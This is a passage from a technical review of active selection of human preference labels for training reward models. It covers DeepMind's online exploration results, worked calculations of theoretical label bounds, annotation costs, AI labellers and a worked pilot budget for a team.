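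The variety of the answers may explain part of the disagreement with Oh and colleagues. Thirty models of different sizes produce answers that vary widely in quality, so a selection rule has more to choose from than when one model writes them all.

### Online exploration at Google DeepMind

The largest reported reduction in labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), in which a Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts. For each prompt, the current model wrote 16 answers, and the algorithm chose two of them for comparison. It updated both a reward model and the language model after every 64 labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the resulting model matched one trained by a conventional method, which collected 200,000 labels on the original model's answers before training.

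The selection rule uses an ensemble of 100 small networks attached to the reward model. Each network predicts the probability that one answer beats the other, and the algorithm chooses the pair on which these predictions vary most. If every network predicts a tie, the variance is zero and the pair has the lowest priority, so the rule distinguishes ties from uncertainty, which ADPO does not. The rule also gives low priority to pairs with an almost certain winner. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral", while the lowest-variance pair was two ways of saying "positive".

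The tenfold saving comes from both selecting which answers to compare and training on the model's latest answers. To separate the two effects, Asghari and colleagues also ran a version that updates just as often but compares two of the 16 answers at random. The selective version did better, and they describe both sources of improvement as enormous. But they show the win rates only as curves and don't state how many labels selection alone saved.

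They also tried updating the language model directly from preferences without a reward model, as DPO does. The best version they found did somewhat better than the conventional method but was not competitive with their own. This may help explain why selection achieved so little in the DPO experiments, where the estimates used to choose pairs also had to come from the model being trained.

The labels came from a simulator. It scored both answers with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, then drew a winner at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. The choices were therefore noisy in exactly the way the theory assumes, without the disagreements and changing standards of real annotators. The same simulator was also used to evaluate the final models. Every prompt received a label, so the algorithm chose which answers to compare but not whether to request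 a label. Asghari and colleagues list prompt selection as future work.

They also project that a million labels would match a billion collected the conventional way. They fitted a curve to the win rates and extended it, in the conventional method's case to 5,000 times the largest number of labels they tested.

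## What the bounds say about how many labels to buy

Without constants and logarithms, APPO's query bound is d²/Δ². For ten features and a gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels, which many teams could afford, but the theorem's full bound is much larger.

### The guaranteed cap with its constants

Take d = 10, Δ = 0.1, L = B = 1 and a failure probability δ of 0.05. Reward differences then never exceed 1, so κ is 0.197. Including κ turns 10,000 into d²/(κ²Δ²) = 10,000/0.0388, or about 260,000. The constants in Ji and colleagues' appendix add three steps:

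1. The logarithmic factor is ι = 42 log(126√d/(Δκ)) + √(8 log(1/δ)) = 416.4 + 4.9 ≈ 421.
2. The threshold is Γ = κΔ/(2√d·ι) = 0.0197/2,665 ≈ 7.4 × 10⁻⁶.
3. The cap is 16dΓ⁻² log(3/Γ) = 160 × (1.83 × 10¹⁰) × 12.9 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹³.

That is a cap of 38 trillion labels. Step 2 uses √d, as the proof does. The lemma as printed has d instead, which would raise the cap to about 400 trillion.

Much of the excess comes from a threshold that is lower than necessary. The guarantee needs 2βΓ to be below 0.1, and these constants make it 0.005. A tighter calculation sets Γ = Δ/(2β), leaves out the unnecessary term in β, and solves two equations together for the number of labels n:

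nΓ² = 2d log(1 + n/d),

β = (1/κ)(1 + √(2d log((1 + n/d)/δ))).

The solution is β ≈ 112, Γ ≈ 0.00045 and n ≈ 1.9 billion. The proof also applies its concentration inequality loosely, since it allows for twice as much noise as a label of 0 or 1 can have and omits a square root. Correcting both reduces β to about 39 and n to about 200 million.

| Calculation | Labels |
|---|---|
| d²/Δ² | 10,000 |
| d²/(κ²Δ²) | 260,000 |
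| Published constants | 38 trillion |
| Γ = Δ/(2β), solved directly | 1.9 billion |
| The same, with the tighter β | 200 million |

An algorithm can request at most one label per round, so a cap above T guarantees no saving. The ADPO experiments had 62,000 pairs, but with ten features even the tightest version of the cap allows about a million labels at Δ = 1, the largest possible gap. β isn't the only reason the cap is so high. Setting β = 1 is far too optimistic for the proof, yet at Δ = 0.1 the cap would still be about 71,000.

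APPO is not unusual in this respect. Zhao and Jun's experimental-design algorithm starts with a warm-up, and they state its exact length. For ten features, the same κ and δ, and a pool of 10,000 pairs, the warm-up alone requires more than 5 million labels, or about 500 per pair.

An algorithm may stop long before it reaches its cap on labels. If the task consisted of ten unrelated pairs, each with a reward difference of 0.1, picking the better answer in one pair with 95% confidence would take about 1,100 labels, so all ten would take about 11,000. The bare formula gives a similar number, but only by coincidence.

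### Real collections and label prices

Real collections are much smaller than these caps. InstructGPT used about 30,000 labels. Anthropic's 2022 collection of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements supplies 70,781 training pairs in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), after the removal of long examples. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, has 10,461 pairs with four human labels each, or about 42,000 labels from 227 annotators. For a narrow task, a few hundred labels can be enough to compare methods. In *PAWS* (2026), ten people each judged 50 pairs of robot videos per task. With these 500 labels, one version of the new method did significantly better than every baseline at opening a door.

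*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to build reward models, gives the most detailed recent account of costs. Fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per label. The paper reports that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification, but the weekly rate over nine months implies only about 80,000 to 120,000.

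At those prices, 10,000 labels cost $1,000 to $7,000 and take this team about a month. The tightest cap, 200 million labels, would cost $20 million to $140 million and take the team well over a thousand years. Specialist judgements would cost more, since $0.70 for five minutes' work is $8.40 an hour and the project explicitly avoided paying for expert annotation.

The number of labels is also a poor guide to their value. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the project's initial data brought almost no improvement, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the previous best open one, which had 70 billion parameters. The project's reward model trained on all the popular public datasets combined averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, below the 69.4 of its model trained on the best single dataset.

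### Planning advice that survives

The constants are useless for setting a budget, but the bound still shows that halving Δ, the smallest reward difference that matters, roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. The lower bounds contain the same factor of 1/Δ², so a better algorithm can't remove it. For a single pair, 95% confidence takes about 270 labels when the rewards differ by 0.2, 1,100 at 0.1, and 4,300 at 0.05. A team should therefore decide which differences are worth paying to detect before it chooses a query rule.

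Using fewer features also reduces the number of labels needed. Halving the number of features, d, divides APPO's bound by four, although the real reduction may be smaller. In the example with unrelated pairs, the number of labels is proportional to d, so halving d only halves it.

Near-certain comparisons reveal little about the size of a reward difference. If the better answer wins 95% of the time, a label gives about a fifth as much information as one on an evenly matched pair, and at 99% it gives a twenty-fifth. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs for which DPO's own estimated reward difference is small, and reports that this produces better reward models and chat models than other selection methods.

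Lopsided pairs can still be good training data. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, the MaxMin rule, which pairs a strong answer with a weak one, raised the chat model's average benchmark score by 0.111, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. If the winner is obvious, a team can train on the pair without paying a person to judge it.

Stopping rules should be based on measured uncertainty rather than on how close two answers seem. Wu and Sun's algorithm, for example, randomly draws pairs of plausible reward models and requests a label only if the two models' estimates of the reward difference between the answers differ, on average, by more than a set amount.

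Annotators also need a way to report ties. Those in *PAWS* had to choose a winner, so a tie produced a random label. The Skywork annotators could discard a pair if they could not decide.

### Estimating d, Δ and κ

Of the three inputs, d is the easiest to estimate, because it requires no labels. The nominal d is the number of features in the reward model, often several thousand if they come from a language model's last layer. With 4,096 features and a gap of 0.1, even the bare formula gives 1.7 billion. Many of those features may hardly vary between answers, though. A common measure of the effective dimension is

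d_eff = Σ s/(s + λ),

where the sum runs over the eigenvalues s of the matrix that adds up vvᵀ for every pair's feature difference v. Suppose λ = 1, ten eigenvalues are 99 and a thousand are 0.01. The nominal dimension is 1,010, but the effective dimension is about 20. A direction with little variation can still matter to users, so a low value doesn't prove that the task is easy.

A dry run is more useful than either number. If the pairs and features are fixed, the widths don't depend on the preference labels, so a team can apply the width test to the unlabelled pool and count how many labels it would request. Repeating this for several thresholds shows how many labels each would use, before the team buys any. The dry run can't show which threshold is accurate enough, and its counts go out of date if training changes the features.

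No team can measure Δ, which is a minimum over all possible answers to all possible prompts. A team can instead set a tolerance, the largest loss per answer it will accept. To relate the tolerance to human judgements, the team can collect repeated labels on a few hundred pairs and look at the win rates. A tolerance of 0.1 corresponds to a win rate of 52.5%. Measuring one pair's win rate to within 2.5 percentage points takes about 1,500 judgements, so with a handful of labels per pair the team can only estimate the overall spread of differences.

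Small groups of annotators also make differences look larger than they are. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) plots the share of annotators who preferred the majority's choice in each comparison. If four annotators are each equally likely to prefer either option, that share averages 69%, because chance alone often produces a split of three to one. Treating this as the true win rate would give an estimated reward difference of 0.79 where there is none. Fitting a model to the individual votes avoids this error.

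Data can set an upper limit on κ but not a lower one. With the logistic curve, the slope at a pair is p(1 − p), so a win rate of 95% means κ is at most 0.0475. If 20 out of 20 people choose the same answer, p could be 90% or 99.999%, and κ could be arbitrarily small. To get a lower limit, a team has to assume a maximum reward difference.

Agreement between annotators offers a way to check the assumed minimum slope of 0.197, which requires that the better answer never wins more than 73% of the time. Two independent annotators would then agree on at most 61% of pairs. The Skywork figures suggest a wider range, since people working without AI tools matched the project's verified labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. An average of 81% means that some pairs have a slope of at most 0.154, which would raise the second figure in the table from 260,000 to at least 420,000.

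### Costs outside the bounds

Tuning the threshold can use up the labels that the threshold is supposed to save. Ji and colleagues tried eight thresholds for ADPO, and the runs used between 3,200 and 58,000 labels each, or 162,000 in total. Runs can share labels, but the run with the highest threshold alone used almost the whole dataset.

The recommended search on a small part of the data would be cheaper, but ADPO requests so many of its labels early that a search on a tenth of the data would greatly overestimate the share of pairs that need labels. In the main run, that share was 85% over the first 100 steps and about 26% overall.

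Checking the result also takes labels. If two reward models disagree on 20% of held-out pairs, detecting a two-percentage-point difference in their accuracy with 80% probability takes about 4,000 held-out labels. The pairs should be chosen at random, because a query rule selects unusual ones.

Requesting labels from people during training might also be slower than collecting them all at once, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge. Their main run took about nine hours and nearly 970 steps. If every step had to wait an hour for annotators, the waiting alone would take about 40 days.

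Larger batches reduce waiting but can contain near-duplicates. In the earlier two-feature example, the width of one pair fell below 0.2 after 23 labels, but if 64 copies of that pair arrived in one batch and the algorithm tested them all before updating, it would request 64 labels. A width-based rule can avoid this by updating its matrix after each selection, without waiting for the answers. ADPO can't do this because its test depends on predictions that change only after training.

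AI labellers remove most of the delay and much of the cost. For its budgeting example, the Skywork project assumes $0.50 for a verified human label and $0.05 for an AI label guided by similar human-labelled examples. It also reports how often each kind of label matched the verified ones:

| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
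| AI with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar examples retrieved for each pair | 93% | 84% |

If the disagreements were random errors, the earlier formula 1/(1 − 2p)² would give the number of AI labels equivalent to one verified label. For the best method, this is about 1.3 labels on objective pairs and 2.2 on subjective ones, which would cost $0.07 and $0.11. For AI alone, it is 4 labels and about 15. However, the project found that different models have strong and different biases, and more labels from a biased judge don't correct its bias.

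Cheap labels also reduce the value of active querying. Reducing 62,000 labels to 16,000 saves $23,000 at $0.50 each, but only $2,300 at $0.05. Other costs can easily exceed $2,300. In the Skywork example, 50,000 human labels and 500,000 AI labels use the entire $50,000, and automatic curation of several million pairs adds another $0.01 per pair.

### A worked pilot

A small experiment gives a better estimate than any of the bounds. Suppose a team has 60,000 unlabelled pairs, pays $0.50 per label and wants a reward model that predicts people's choices. The pilot has five steps:

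1. Label 4,000 random pairs and keep them for testing only.
2. Label another 2,000 random pairs. Train reward models on the first 250, 500, 1,000 and all 2,000, repeating each run with several random seeds.
3. Fit a learning curve to the test accuracies.
4. Start again from the first 500 random labels and let the active rule choose 1,500 more, in batches the annotators can finish in a day or two.
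5. Compare the two models trained on 2,000 labels, using the same test pairs.

This needs 7,500 labels and costs $3,750. At the Skywork team's pace, it would take about three or four weeks. The 3,500 training labels remain useful whichever method performs better.

Suppose the accuracies with random selection are 60.0%, 64.4%, 67.5% and 69.7%. The curve 75 − 237/√n, where n is the number of labels, fits these points. On this curve, 73% accuracy takes about 14,000 labels and 74% takes about 56,000. The 75% ceiling may reflect noisy labels, a limited model or both.

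Suppose the active rule reaches 71.25% with its 2,000 labels. According to the curve, random selection would need 4,000 to match it, so the active rule appears to halve the number of labels needed. But if the two models disagree on 20% of test pairs, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 points, which means the active rule's 2,000 labels could match anywhere from 2,100 to 10,000 random ones. Differences between training runs add further uncertainty.

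The decision then depends on the target:

| Target accuracy | Cost with random selection | Saving if active labels are worth twice as much | Saving at the low end of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | $7,000 | $3,500 | $440 |
| 74% | $28,000 | $14,000 | $1,750 |

For 73%, the team should probably keep selecting at random, because the delay and engineering work could cost more than the likely saving. For 74%, active selection is worth pursuing, but the team should continue with both methods for a few more batches before committing. An early advantage may not last, as Muldrew and colleagues' film-review experiment showed.

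After that, the team needs a rule for when to stop buying labels. The Skywork project suggests stopping when another million curated pairs would add less than a chosen amount, such as 0.3 points, to the average benchmark score. A smaller project can apply the same rule to batches of 1,000. On the curve above, going from 2,000 to 3,000 labels adds about one point, while going from 14,000 to 15,000 adds only 0.07. That gain is too small to detect with 4,000 test labels, so the team should rely on the fitted curve and check whether uncertainty on new prompts is still falling.

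Finally, the team should train a policy with each reward model and have people compare the answers on new prompts, since better predictions don't guarantee better answers. Oh and colleagues conclude that win rates alone are not enough to judge a selection method, so the team should also test abilities that preference training might damage.
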